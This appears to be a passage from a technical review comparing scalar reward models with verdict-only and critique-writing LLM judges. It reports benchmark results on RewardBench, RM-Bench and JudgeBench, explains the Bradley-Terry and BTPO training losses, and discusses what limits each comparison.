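Critiques in 2024 were typically a few hundred tokens long, while reasoning models often write thousands. *Think-RM* tests whether a judge does better with one long line of thought or many short ones. Hong and colleagues had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, judge each training pair ten times, and kept the longest reasoning that reached the right verdict. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 6,000 such examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained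 the same model on short critiques that QwQ had written for the same pairs.

On RM-Bench, the short-critique judge scored 68.6% with 16 votes, using about 6,300 tokens per question. The long-reasoning judge scored 75.1% with a single output of about 1,800 tokens. On RewardBench, the short-critique judge scored 79.3% and the long-reasoning judge scored 86.4%. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark closer to the training data, the difference was only about one point.

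Reinforcement learning did not always raise accuracy. On RM-Bench, the long-reasoning judge scored 75.2% after fine-tuning alone, with outputs of about 3,200 tokens. Reinforcement learning then nearly halved the output length and left accuracy unchanged. On the held-out part of the training dataset, however, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 81.5%.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) skips the fine-tuning stage and goes directly to reinforcement learning, using rewards of +1 and −1 on about 420,000 preference pairs. It needs no written critiques, but it starts from Qwen models that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

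Guo and colleagues also used the same pairs and base model to train a judge that gives its verdict directly, without reasoning first. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 98.3% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 90.9% for the direct judge. On the harder chat questions, the reasoning judge did worse, scoring 81.1% compared with 85.1%.

Guo and colleagues use tournaments to compare more than two answers, since their judge accepts exactly two at a time. A knockout tournament finds the best of 32 answers in 31 comparisons. For reinforcement learning, they compare answers in pairs and convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess.

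### Form and length

Longer reasoning improved judges in some experiments but not in others. Chen and colleagues trained and tested a 14-billion-parameter judge with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy rose with the limit. Hong and colleagues found that the longest reasoning for each pair made better training data than the shortest. But in *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) got a worse judge when they chose the 1,000 examples with the longest reasoning from a larger set (74.2% on RewardBench) than when they chose at random (75.4%). They attribute this to a loss of variety, because the longest examples were often about code or math.

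In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the form of the reasoning should suit the task. Their "breadth" critiques merge the points from several independent critiques and cover many criteria, while their "depth" critiques first solve the task, then use that solution to judge the answers on a few criteria. They train their judge, Mix-GRM, on breadth critiques for matters of preference and depth critiques for questions with a correct answer, then apply ordinary reinforcement learning on verdicts.

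The table compares it with judges that learned only one form and with a baseline that learned from unstructured critiques. All started from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Form of critique | Preference, before RL | Preference, after RL | Correctness, before RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2% | 68.9% | 72.2% | 76.4% |
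| Breadth only | 69.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 71.5% |
| Depth only | 65.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| Mix-GRM | 70.0% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 78.7% |

The breadth judge wrote the longest critiques, averaging 824 tokens against 702 for the depth judge and 731 for Mix-GRM, yet after reinforcement learning it was 6.2 points behind the depth judge on correctness. The form of a critique therefore clearly matters on correctness questions. On preference questions, the depth judge started 3.4 points behind the breadth judge and caught up completely, so the case for breadth on preference is weaker than the case for depth on correctness.

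Reinforcement learning also led Mix-GRM to use the intended form more often, on 95% of test questions instead of 73%, although the reward depended only on the verdict. The experiment varies the form and keeps length roughly constant, so it cannot show whether form or length matters more.

### What right-or-wrong rewards leave out

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, object to rewarding a judge with 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. This reward trains the judge to be right as often as possible, whereas a scalar reward model learns by maximising the probability of the annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry model. In the pointwise version of J1, for example, scores of 9 and 2 receive the same reward as scores of 6 and 5.

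Their alternative keeps the Bradley-Terry model and adds the critique to it. The judge scores one answer at a time by the probability of "Yes" after a critique, as the verifier of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues does. The dataset records which answer won but not the reasoning behind the choice, so the correct probability has to average over every critique that the judge might have written. Let p₊ be the average probability of "Yes" for the preferred answer and p₋ the average for the rejected one:

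P(preferred answer wins) = p₊ / (p₊ + p₋)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula from earlier with log p as the score. The loss is the negative logarithm, which splits into two terms:

loss = −log p₊ + log(p₊ + p₋)

Each term contains the logarithm of an average over critiques. A common shortcut replaces it with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger, by Jensen's inequality. Because the first term has a minus sign, the shortcut can only raise the loss there, so minimizing the substitute also limits the true loss. In the second term the shortcut can only lower the loss, so a small substitute no longer guarantees that the true loss is small.

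Feng and colleagues therefore work out the gradient of the loss directly. The gradient, written ∇, describes how a quantity responds to small changes in the model's weights:

∇loss = −w × (∇log p₊ − ∇log p₋), where w = p₋ / (p₊ + p₋)

The factor w is the probability that the judge currently gives to the wrong outcome, so training concentrates on the pairs the judge gets wrong. To estimate the averages, the judge samples four critiques of each answer. Each critique's share of the credit or blame is its probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of all four probabilities.

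Suppose the critiques of the preferred answer end with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and those of the rejected answer average 0.25. Then p₊ is 0.5, the preferred answer wins with probability 0.67, and w is 0.33. The first critique gets 45% of the credit for the preferred answer and the last gets 5%. If the two averages were swapped, w would double to 0.67.

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, GRPO gives a pair that the judge usually gets wrong no more weight than one it usually gets right. In the walk-through, six of the eight outputs were right, each with an advantage of 0.54, for a total upward push of about 3.2. If only two had been right, each would have had an advantage of 1.62, for the same total. With the share of right verdicts as the probability, the Bradley-Terry weight would be three times as large for the harder pair.

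Feng and colleagues tested their method, BTPO, on four small models and three kinds of preference data. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, Bradley-Terry loss | 67.4% | 63.4% | 80.4% |
| Pairwise judge, GRPO | 65.3% | 53.4% | 50.2% |
| Pointwise judge, GRPO | 58.7% | 50.0% | 58.4% |
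| BTPO | 72.2% | 65.2% | 84.2% |

BTPO beat the scalar model in all twelve combinations of model and data, by 1.3 to 9.1 points. The gain depends on the weight w. Without it, accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness and from 81.6% to 62.1% on math. A scalar model that read critiques from the untrained Llama did about as well as one that read none, so the gain also depends on learning to write useful critiques.

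The comparison with GRPO is less convincing. The GRPO judges had no fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and many scored at or near chance. Feng and colleagues counted any score below 50% as 50%, and they attribute such scores mostly to wrongly formatted outputs. A published RM-R1 model that did have fine-tuning also reached only 55.0% on their math pairs. But the fine-tuned judge in *Think-RM* learned from right-or-wrong rewards and still beat a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs. The objection is mathematically sound, but a judge that is fine-tuned first can evidently do well without the correction.

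### A direct comparison with classifiers

*Think-J* also tests right-or-wrong rewards after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues picked 707 varied and difficult preference pairs, had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning for them, and fine-tuned the judge on the result. They then trained it further, either online with GRPO or offline with DPO. In the offline version, a second model was told which verdict to defend and wrote reasoning for it, which supplied a contrasting example for DPO. After training on HelpSteer2, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1% on RewardBench with the online version and 83.2% with the offline one, so most of the gain over the untrained model's 68.8% did not require online training.

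For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model (a Bradley-Terry classifier) from the same base models and preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model and training data | Classifier, overall | Think-J, overall | Classifier, reasoning | Think-J, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 79.7% | 81.1% | 85.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 83.9% | 84.1% | 91.8% | 77.8% |
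| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 79.0% | 82.0% | 76.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 77.3% | 85.3% | 61.4% | 80.4% |

Think-J has the higher overall score in every row, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the base model. With Llama, the classifier does far better on reasoning questions, though one would expect the opposite if written reasoning helped most with math and code. The comparison also favours Think-J because its scores are the better of the offline and online results, and because it learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as well as from the labels.

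Huang and colleagues also split the HH-RLHF data into four groups by quality, as scored by another reward model. On the two better groups, the classifier matched or beat Think-J. On the two worse groups, the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply, sometimes below chance, while Think-J's stayed fairly stable. Many labels in those groups were probably reversed, because a model that scores below chance has learned a pattern that is systematically wrong.

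## Whether the gain comes from the writing or the output format

Think-J and the classifier differ in the critique, the output format and the teacher's reasoning, so a gap in accuracy could come from any of them. Other experiments change fewer things at a time, either by removing the critique from a generative judge or by adding one to a scalar model.

### A word in place of a number

The arithmetic gives little reason to expect much from the format alone. A language model's output layer holds a list of learned weights for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the last hidden state by a token's weights and adds up the results, which gives that token a raw score called a logit. If "Yes" and "No" are the only plausible next tokens, then

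P("Yes") = σ(z_yes − z_no)

where z is a token's logit. The difference between two weighted sums of the same hidden state is itself a weighted sum of that hidden state, which is exactly what a scalar head computes. A verdict-only judge that grades one answer at a time is therefore close to a scalar model with a question added to its prompt. Its weights start from what the model has already learned about "Yes" and "No", whereas a new scalar head usually starts from random ones.

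Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier whose output format is close to that of a verdict-only verifier, because it reads the logit of a special token in the vocabulary. Their verdict-only verifier did about as well as this classifier or slightly better across math and string tasks. Even that small lead may not come from the format, since the verifier was also trained to write correct solutions. Adding a critique raised best-of-N results on these tasks by much more.

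Mahan and colleagues found a similar tie on general requests. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, their Bradley-Terry model and their verdict-only judge both scored about 73 to 74%. So did PairRM, which reads two answers together and outputs no text. On UltraInteract, all three scored around 94%.

### The same comparison on unfamiliar data

The tie does not hold on out-of-distribution data, which differs in kind from the training data. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar model and a verdict-only judge on the same pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public collection of preference data. The judge reads both answers and outputs "A" or "B" with no critique. The table shows accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, on RewardBench and on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

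| Model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 8B | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Verdict-only, 8B | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Scalar, 3B | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Verdict-only, 3B | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

The scalar model beats the verdict-only judge on familiar data but loses to it elsewhere. The Unified-Feedback test has only 1,000 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points and the scalar model's lead could be partly due to chance, though it appears at both sizes. The six-point gaps on RewardBench are too large to be explained by chance.

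Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that a scalar model overfits easily because the ranking loss is such a direct signal. They think the judge generalises better because it has the harder task of handling an instruction and two answers in one sequence. This explanation is mostly about the judge's input, which the experiment changes along with the output. Comparing two answers directly might help whatever the output format.

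On RewardBench, the verdict-only judge of Mahan and colleagues scored 78.9%, ahead of both PairRM and the Bradley-Terry model. PairRM also reads both answers together, so doing this is probably not the only reason for the judge's lead, though the comparison is only a partial check.

Another possible explanation is that scalar training damages the underlying language model. Wang, Gan and colleagues also trained scalar models with an added next-token loss, which is meant to preserve what the language model knows. At 8 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 74.1% to 77.4%, closing more than half the gap to the verdict-only judge without changing the output format. At 3 billion, it lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 71.2%, so the added loss does not reliably help.

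The training objectives themselves differ less than one might think. Let d be the logit of the correct verdict minus the logit of the wrong one. The verdict-only judge's loss is then −log σ(d), which is the Bradley-Terry loss with logits in place of scores. GRAM adds label smoothing, a technique that moves a small share ε of the target probability to the wrong verdict. The loss becomes

loss = −log σ(d) + ε × d

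The plain loss keeps falling as d grows, so training keeps pushing the judge towards greater confidence. With smoothing at GRAM's setting of ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when d is about 2.2, where the judge assigns the correct verdict a probability of 90%. Smoothing alone added only 0.7 points on RewardBench for the larger model and 0.2 for the smaller.

The full GRAM recipe adds a stage before preference training in which the model learns to write both answers to each prompt without being told which is better. The resulting judge writes no critique, but it scored 85.1% on RewardBench at 8 billion parameters and 83.6% at 3 billion, about five points above the ordinary verdict-only judges. If a critique-writing judge has also had extra training, a gain of this size could therefore come from the training.

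However, GRAM lists the option of reasoning before the verdict as a strength of the generative format, and some of the same researchers added critiques a few months later.

### A critique before a scalar head

Ankner and colleagues tested the opposite change by having the model write a critique before scoring, while keeping the scalar head and the Bradley-Terry loss. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. All four categories improved at both sizes, and on chat and safety the 8-billion-parameter model with critiques scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter scalar model. Both kinds of model output a number, so the output format cannot explain these gains.

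The benefit was much smaller when the reward models were used to choose between answers. Ankner and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 500 demanding requests from the ArenaHard benchmark, and each reward model picked one answer per request. Picking with the critique-writing model raised the win rate against a fixed opponent by 1.84 points at the smaller model size and 0.89 at the larger. Choosing the best of several answers, known as best-of-N, is also a less demanding test than training a policy against the judge. Researchers ran that kind of training in 2026 with both verdict-only and reasoning judges.

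The larger concern is that the critique-writing model had far more of the teacher's knowledge to learn from. The teacher, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, produced both the preference labels and the training critiques, and it also judged ArenaHard. The scalar model learned only from the labels. A label carries at most one bit of information about which of two answers is better, while a critique can identify a wrong step or a false claim. Part of the critique-writing model's gain may therefore come from the teacher's knowledge.

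The stage 2 experiment described earlier weakens this explanation, because access to the teacher's text was not enough to beat the plain scalar model at 8 billion parameters. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because the successful version also learned to write critiques by imitating the teacher and might have done worse without that help. Feng and colleagues found that critiques from an untrained Llama did little for a scalar model. Evidently, extra text doesn't help much unless the critiques are good, and here the skill of writing them came from a model with 405 billion parameters.

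Critique training also uses a next-token loss alongside the Bradley-Terry loss. In the GRAM experiments, a similar loss changed a scalar model's accuracy on RewardBench by several points, even though the model wrote nothing when scoring. The next-token loss could therefore account for some of the gain that Ankner and colleagues report.

### A critique before a word

Without further training, a model judges much more accurately when it writes a critique first. Mahan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback pairs. It scored 52.3%, barely above chance, when it gave only a verdict, and 67.8% when it wrote a critique first. On RewardBench, the scores were 60.6% and 75.2%.

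Training removed this advantage on data similar to the training set. The trained verdict-only judge matched the best critique-writing judge on UltraFeedback and beat it by about four points on UltraInteract, even though the critique-writing judge used 32 votes. A model can apparently learn to recognise the better answer in a single pass on such data, even in math and code.

Writing a critique also helped on RewardBench, where the critique-writing judge trained with DPO scored 81.9% and the verdict-only judge scored 78.9%. Most of that lead came from safety questions, where the critique-writing judge got 91.0% right and the best model that wrote no critique got 81.8%. The two judges scored about the same in the other categories. When the judges were trained on UltraInteract, the gap on RewardBench's reasoning questions was much wider, at 87.2% against 70.8%.

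A later experiment puts all three designs next to each other. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM-R²*, trained a scalar model, a verdict-only judge and a critique-writing judge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All three used the same one million labeled pairs. These are their scores on RM-Bench:

| Domain | Scalar | Verdict-only | Critique, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 70.2% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
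| Math | 78.3% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| Code | 70.1% | 72.5% | 80.6% |
| Safety | 85.4% | 88.6% | 96.2% |
| Average | 76.0% | 79.2% | 85.7% |

Switching from a scalar model to a verdict-only one added 3.2 points on average, and writing a critique first added another 6.5. The format change helped most on chat, where the critique added only 1.2 points. In the other domains, the critique added between 7.6 and 8.7 points. The split was similar for the 3-billion-parameter versions, with 1.5 points from the format and 6.7 from the critique.

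The last step changes much more than the writing. The labeled pairs came without reasons, so Wang, Mu and colleagues trained a separate model, built on the larger Qwen3-14B, to explain why the winning answer won, using about 40,500 examples with human-written feedback. This model then explained all one million labels, and they trained the judge on the explanations. Three further rounds each added half a million unlabeled pairs, for which the judge predicted the winner and the Qwen model supplied the reasons. Finally, they trained the judge on the human feedback itself. The scalar and verdict-only models had none of this, so the 6.5 points are the combined effect of writing, more data and a stronger teacher.

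Extra data alone less easily explains the uneven gains, because more data would presumably have helped with chat as well. The gains were also uneven on JudgeBench, where the critique-writing judge scored 14.3 points higher than the verdict-only one on reasoning questions and 2.1 points higher on coding, but practically no higher on knowledge or math. I expect writing to help a judge most when it has steps to work through, and most of these results fit that.

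 The flat math score is an exception.

### Where writing lowers accuracy

The clearest evidence against critiques comes from short stories. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected stories from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts and vote on one another's work. They paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as preferred. They kept only pairs in which the preferred story was posted later, so that it could not have won just by being online longer. They also balanced the pairs by length, because the preferred story had been the longer one in about 65% of them. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

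The best scalar model agreed with the readers' votes on 78% of the test pairs, and the best verdict-only judge did slightly worse. A judge that wrote a critique first agreed on 72%, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 73% with no training on the stories. With 2,480 test pairs, the six-point gap between the scalar model and the critique-writing judge is much larger than chance would explain.

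The critique-writing judge improved with model size, reaching 74%, while the verdict-only judge did about as well with 1 billion parameters as with 7 or 8 billion. In a 2025 preprint, Fein and colleagues call verdict-only judges the most consistent across base models and sizes.

Their explanation is that step-by-step reasoning helps with math and code but adds "textual noise" when a model judges how good a story is. Of the features they examined in the models' explanations, discussion of the plot best predicted a correct verdict, but most features were barely related to accuracy. This fits the idea that much of what readers respond to in a story is hard to explain.

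The training recipe is an equally plausible explanation. The judge learned by imitating critiques from GPT-4.1, which agrees with the readers only 70.2% of the time, so the judge's 72% is roughly the accuracy of the model it imitated. Mahan and colleagues saw a larger loss on general requests, where a judge trained on GPT-4's critiques scored about 11 points below their verdict-only judge. Their DPO judge, which learned from its own critiques, had no such deficit. Fein and colleagues also used a single critique per pair, but voting over several would probably not recover six points, since it added less than two for that DPO judge on general requests.

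Still, the training method may not explain everything. Guo and colleagues trained their reasoning judge with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and it also scored lower than a direct judge on RewardBench's harder chat questions.

### The results side by side

In this table, "familiar" means that the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. Effects are in percentage points.

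| Source | Task | Change made | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Math and string tasks | Scalar to verdict-only | Equal or slightly higher |
| Mahan and colleagues | General requests, familiar | Scalar to verdict-only | About equal |
| Wang, Gan and colleagues | Mixed requests, familiar | Scalar to verdict-only | −2.5 (8B), −3.0 (3B) |
| Wang, Gan and colleagues | RewardBench | Scalar to verdict-only | +5.9 (8B), +6.0 (3B) |
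| Wang, Mu and colleagues | RM-Bench | Scalar to verdict-only | +3.2 (8B), +1.5 (3B) |
| Fein and colleagues | Short stories, familiar | Scalar to verdict-only | Marginally lower |
| Ankner and colleagues | RewardBench | Critique added to scalar head | +4.65 (8B), +5.84 (70B) |
| Mahan and colleagues | General requests, familiar | Critique added to verdict | About equal |
| Mahan and colleagues | Math, code and logic, familiar | Critique added to verdict | About −4 |
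| Mahan and colleagues | RewardBench | Critique added to verdict | +3.0 |
| Wang, Mu and colleagues | RM-Bench | Critique added to verdict | +6.5 (8B), +6.7 (3B) |
| Fein and colleagues | Short stories, familiar | Critique added to verdict | About −6 |
| Guo and colleagues | RewardBench, reasoning | Critique added to verdict | +7.4 (32B) |
| Guo and colleagues | RewardBench, harder chat | Critique added to verdict | −4.0 (32B) |

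Changing the output format gains little or nothing on familiar data. It gains up to six points on other benchmarks, but only in experiments where the judge also reads both answers at once. Writing a critique helps even when the output is still a number, so the writing has its own effect. The gains are largest on reasoning, code and safety, and they shrink or become losses on chat and stories.

The loss on stories could come from the subject or from the test data's similarity to the training data. Except for the math verifiers of Zhang and colleagues, the critiques that helped did so on benchmarks unlike the training data, while LitBench tests its judges on data similar to what they were trained on. Fein and colleagues also tested their best model on five other sets of writing comparisons, and it scored between 47% and 54% on four of them. A critique-writing judge might have done better on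 those sets, or just as badly.

None of these comparisons trains both models on data from the same teacher. One way to do so would be to fine-tune a scalar model on the critiques first, then have it score answers without writing anything. If it matched the critique-writing model's accuracy, the critiques would have been useful for training but unnecessary for scoring.

The comparisons also don't equalize computation. A verdict-only judge decides in one pass, while writing a critique gives the model hundreds of extra steps, and the judges of Mahan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues typically wrote 32 critiques. A fair comparison would use a larger scalar model, or the average of several scalar models, with the same total computation. Testing a judge that writes filler text of the same length would show whether the critique's content matters or only the extra computation.

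## Accuracy on preference benchmarks

Developers who need a reward model usually choose among released ones, which differ in base model, data and training all at once. In published comparisons, judges that write critiques often score highest. One example is the table in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), by Wang, Liu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team. These are four of its rows for RM-Bench, where guessing scores 50%. RationaleRM is the team's own judge, trained on human reasons as well as verdicts.

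| Model | Kind | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 71.8% | 59.2% | 56.6% | 94.3% | 70.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 70.1% |
| RM-R1, 32B | Critique, then verdict | 74.2% | 91.8% | 74.1% | 95.4% | 83.9% |
| RationaleRM, 30B | Critique, then verdict | 74.9% | 95.5% | 84.4% | 93.6% | 87.1% |

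The two kinds of reward model score about the same on safety. The models that write critiques lead by more than 30 points in math, and the scalar models do little better than guessing in code. The small lead in chat could be due to chance, because RM-Bench has only 129 chat prompts, compared with 529 for math, 441 for safety and 228 for code (*Reason Only When Needed*, 2026). With 129 prompts, a score near 75% has a standard error of up to 3.8 points.

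Both scalar models date from 2024 and come from one company, Skywork AI, which trained them on about 80,000 preference pairs. They are therefore weak evidence about scalar models in general.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

In July 2025 the same company released a much stronger series, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The team kept the scalar head and the Bradley-Terry loss, used base models of at most 8 billion parameters, and focused on the data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and selected 26 million for training.

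The selection had two stages. In the first, fewer than 20 trained annotators checked pairs with the help of search engines and language models. The team trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs that it ranked wrongly, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A group of language models then labeled the retrieved pairs, with comparable human-labeled pairs as examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, which used no annotators, language models relabeled pairs that the reward model ranked differently from their original labels, and a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the data further.

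How the training pairs were selected mattered more than how many there were. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unselected pairs to the starting data improved accuracy by almost nothing, while a model trained on about 290,000 selected pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The best-known model in the series, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scores 92.8% on RM-Bench, higher than any judge in the Qwen team's table, which doesn't include this model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report its RM-Bench results by difficulty rather than by domain, but the average implies a minimum math score. Because the four domains are weighted equally, a model with perfect scores in chat, code and safety would still need at least 71% in math to average 92.8%. That minimum is more than ten points above the 2024 models' math scores.

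The results by difficulty also weaken the common criticism that scalar models reward style. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, version 0.2 of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gets only 42.1% right, which is worse than guessing. The new 8-billion-parameter model gets 86.5%, and the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge of Guo and colleagues gets 76.3%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the old Skywork data scored 42.4% on the hard comparisons. The 27-billion-parameter model is three times as large and did no better, which suggests that the bias comes from the data.

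Generative judges helped label the newer data. The labeling models included reasoning models and, near the end, systems that could search the web. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores an answer without writing anything, but it was trained on labels that other models had produced by reading, checking and voting. Its success shows that a scalar reward model can learn a great deal from such labels, but it is unclear how good the model would be without them.

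### The three benchmarks together

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) includes a comparison on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Its system, also called Skill-RM, is Qwen3.5-27B with no further training, and it can open a file of judging instructions and run short Python checks before it decides. "Prompted" in the table means the same model with an ordinary judging prompt.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
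|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | Scalar | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% | 85.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 78.2% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 78.1% |
| RM-R1, 32B | Trained judge | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.1% | 70.4% |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | Trained judge | 70.1% | 85.4% | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Prompted judge | 81.1% | 89.8% | 80.8% | 83.9% |
| Skill-RM, Qwen3.5-27B | Judge with tools | 85.0% | 91.5% | 82.1% | 86.2% |

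Skill-RM leads the 8-billion-parameter scalar model by only 0.6 points, too little to mean much. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained an experimental version of the scalar model, adding pairs from the discarded 14 million with their labels reversed because they suspected many had been labelled the wrong way round. This version averages 88.6% on the same three benchmarks, which puts it ahead of Skill-RM without extra material. Skill-RM can reach 89.1%, but only when it is given material such as reference answers for each question, which the scalar models do not get.

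On these benchmarks, judges therefore outclass the scalar models of 2024 but not newer ones. Chen, Jiang and colleagues include only two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so the comparison provides little evidence about the strongest closed models.

The scalar result depends on a single model, which is one reason for caution. The Qwen3 version was trained on the same 26 million pairs and has about the same number of parameters, yet it scores ten points lower on RM-Bench. Test questions could have leaked into the 40 million public pairs, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter search that included the answers found no further cases. A leak also would not easily explain why only one version did so well, since both used the same data.

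Both kinds of reward model look weaker on IF-RewardBench, a newer benchmark on which they rank several answers by how well they follow instructions. Scores measure agreement with the correct ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report scores of 0.13 for the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.07 for the Reward Reasoning Model and 0.05 for a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1. Qwen3.5-27B scores 0.41 with only a prompt, while the older Qwen2.5-72B scores 0.05. A recent general-purpose model did far better than any of the specialised reward models, so the age of the underlying language model probably matters more here than the output format.

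### Where scalar models still trail

JudgeBench scores by domain are available for the stronger scalar model. The table compares it with RationaleRM, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort setting, and the scalar model's own 2024 predecessor.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% |
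| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B (scalar) | 76.6% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 78.6% |
| RationaleRM, 30B | 73.4% | 89.8% | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% |

The new scalar model leads on knowledge and, slightly, on math. It trails by 14 points on reasoning and by 17 to 21 on coding. The coding set has only 42 pairs, so each pair is worth 2.4 points, but even a 17-point gap represents seven pairs. Knowledge questions often depend on a fact, and writing at length does not supply that fact if the model lacks it.

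On RewardBench 2 the pattern is less clear. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three general models from 2025. Their scalar model beats all three on safety, focus and factuality, where it scores 84.6% against 82.7% for Claude Opus 4, the best of them. On precise instruction following, which is hard for nearly every model on the list, it scores 66.2%, while the general models score between 41.9% and 55.3%. This gap is surprising, since a judge could in principle count words or check a format step by step. Gemini leads on math, with 81.1% to the scalar model's 77.6%, and Gemini and Claude Opus 4 are about two points ahead on ties.

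### Two models from the same human labels

None of these comparisons holds the data fixed. Among large models, the closest to a matched test is in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia. They released 40,476 preference pairs in four subsets: general requests, science and engineering, code, and languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair, and those judging the specialist subsets had relevant degrees, programming experience or language skills. Annotators could search the internet but not use language models.

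The team trained a scalar model and a critique-writing judge on the same labels. The scalar model started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and used a Bradley-Terry loss that gives more weight to strong preferences. They trained the judge with reinforcement learning, using a recipe close to DeepSeek-GRM's. The table shows both models after training on different subsets of the data and on an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2. "English" combines the first three subsets. For these results, the judge writes a single critique.

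| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, judge | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5% | 82.7% | 68.9% | 75.1% |
| English | 79.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 84.2% | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.3% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 72.0% |

When both are trained on the same data, the critique-writing judge beats the scalar model by 1.8 to 4.4 points on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench it leads by 2.9 to 6.2 points in three of the four comparisons and ties in the other. The paper's headline comparison uses the best model of each kind on each benchmark, with the judge scoring 84.2% to the scalar model's 82.4% on RM-Bench and 75.1% to 73.7% on JudgeBench. This understates the judge's usual lead, because a different scalar model is best on each benchmark. Adding the multilingual data to the English data lowered the scalar model's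 scores on both benchmarks, while the judge stayed about level on RM-Bench and improved on JudgeBench.

The judge's lead on RM-Bench comes entirely from math and code. Across the three HelpSteer3 rows, it scores 8 to 10 points higher than the scalar model in math and 5 to 9 points higher in code. On safety, it is level or about a point behind. On chat, the two are about level in two rows, but in the multilingual row the scalar model leads by nine points, 86.2% to 77.2%.

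In the same experiment, Wang, Zeng and colleagues changed only the training data of a scalar 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It scored 69.3% on RM-Bench math when trained on Skywork's 2024 data and 84.5% when trained on the English part of HelpSteer3. The 30-point gap in the Qwen team's table shrinks to about seven points when the scalar model has a large base model and good labels.

The comparison is seriously flawed because the two models have different starting points. Wang, Zeng and colleagues first tried to train the judge from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the scalar model's starting point, but failed. Training worked only after they switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a related model that had already learned to reason before answering. They conclude that the generative approach needs such a model.

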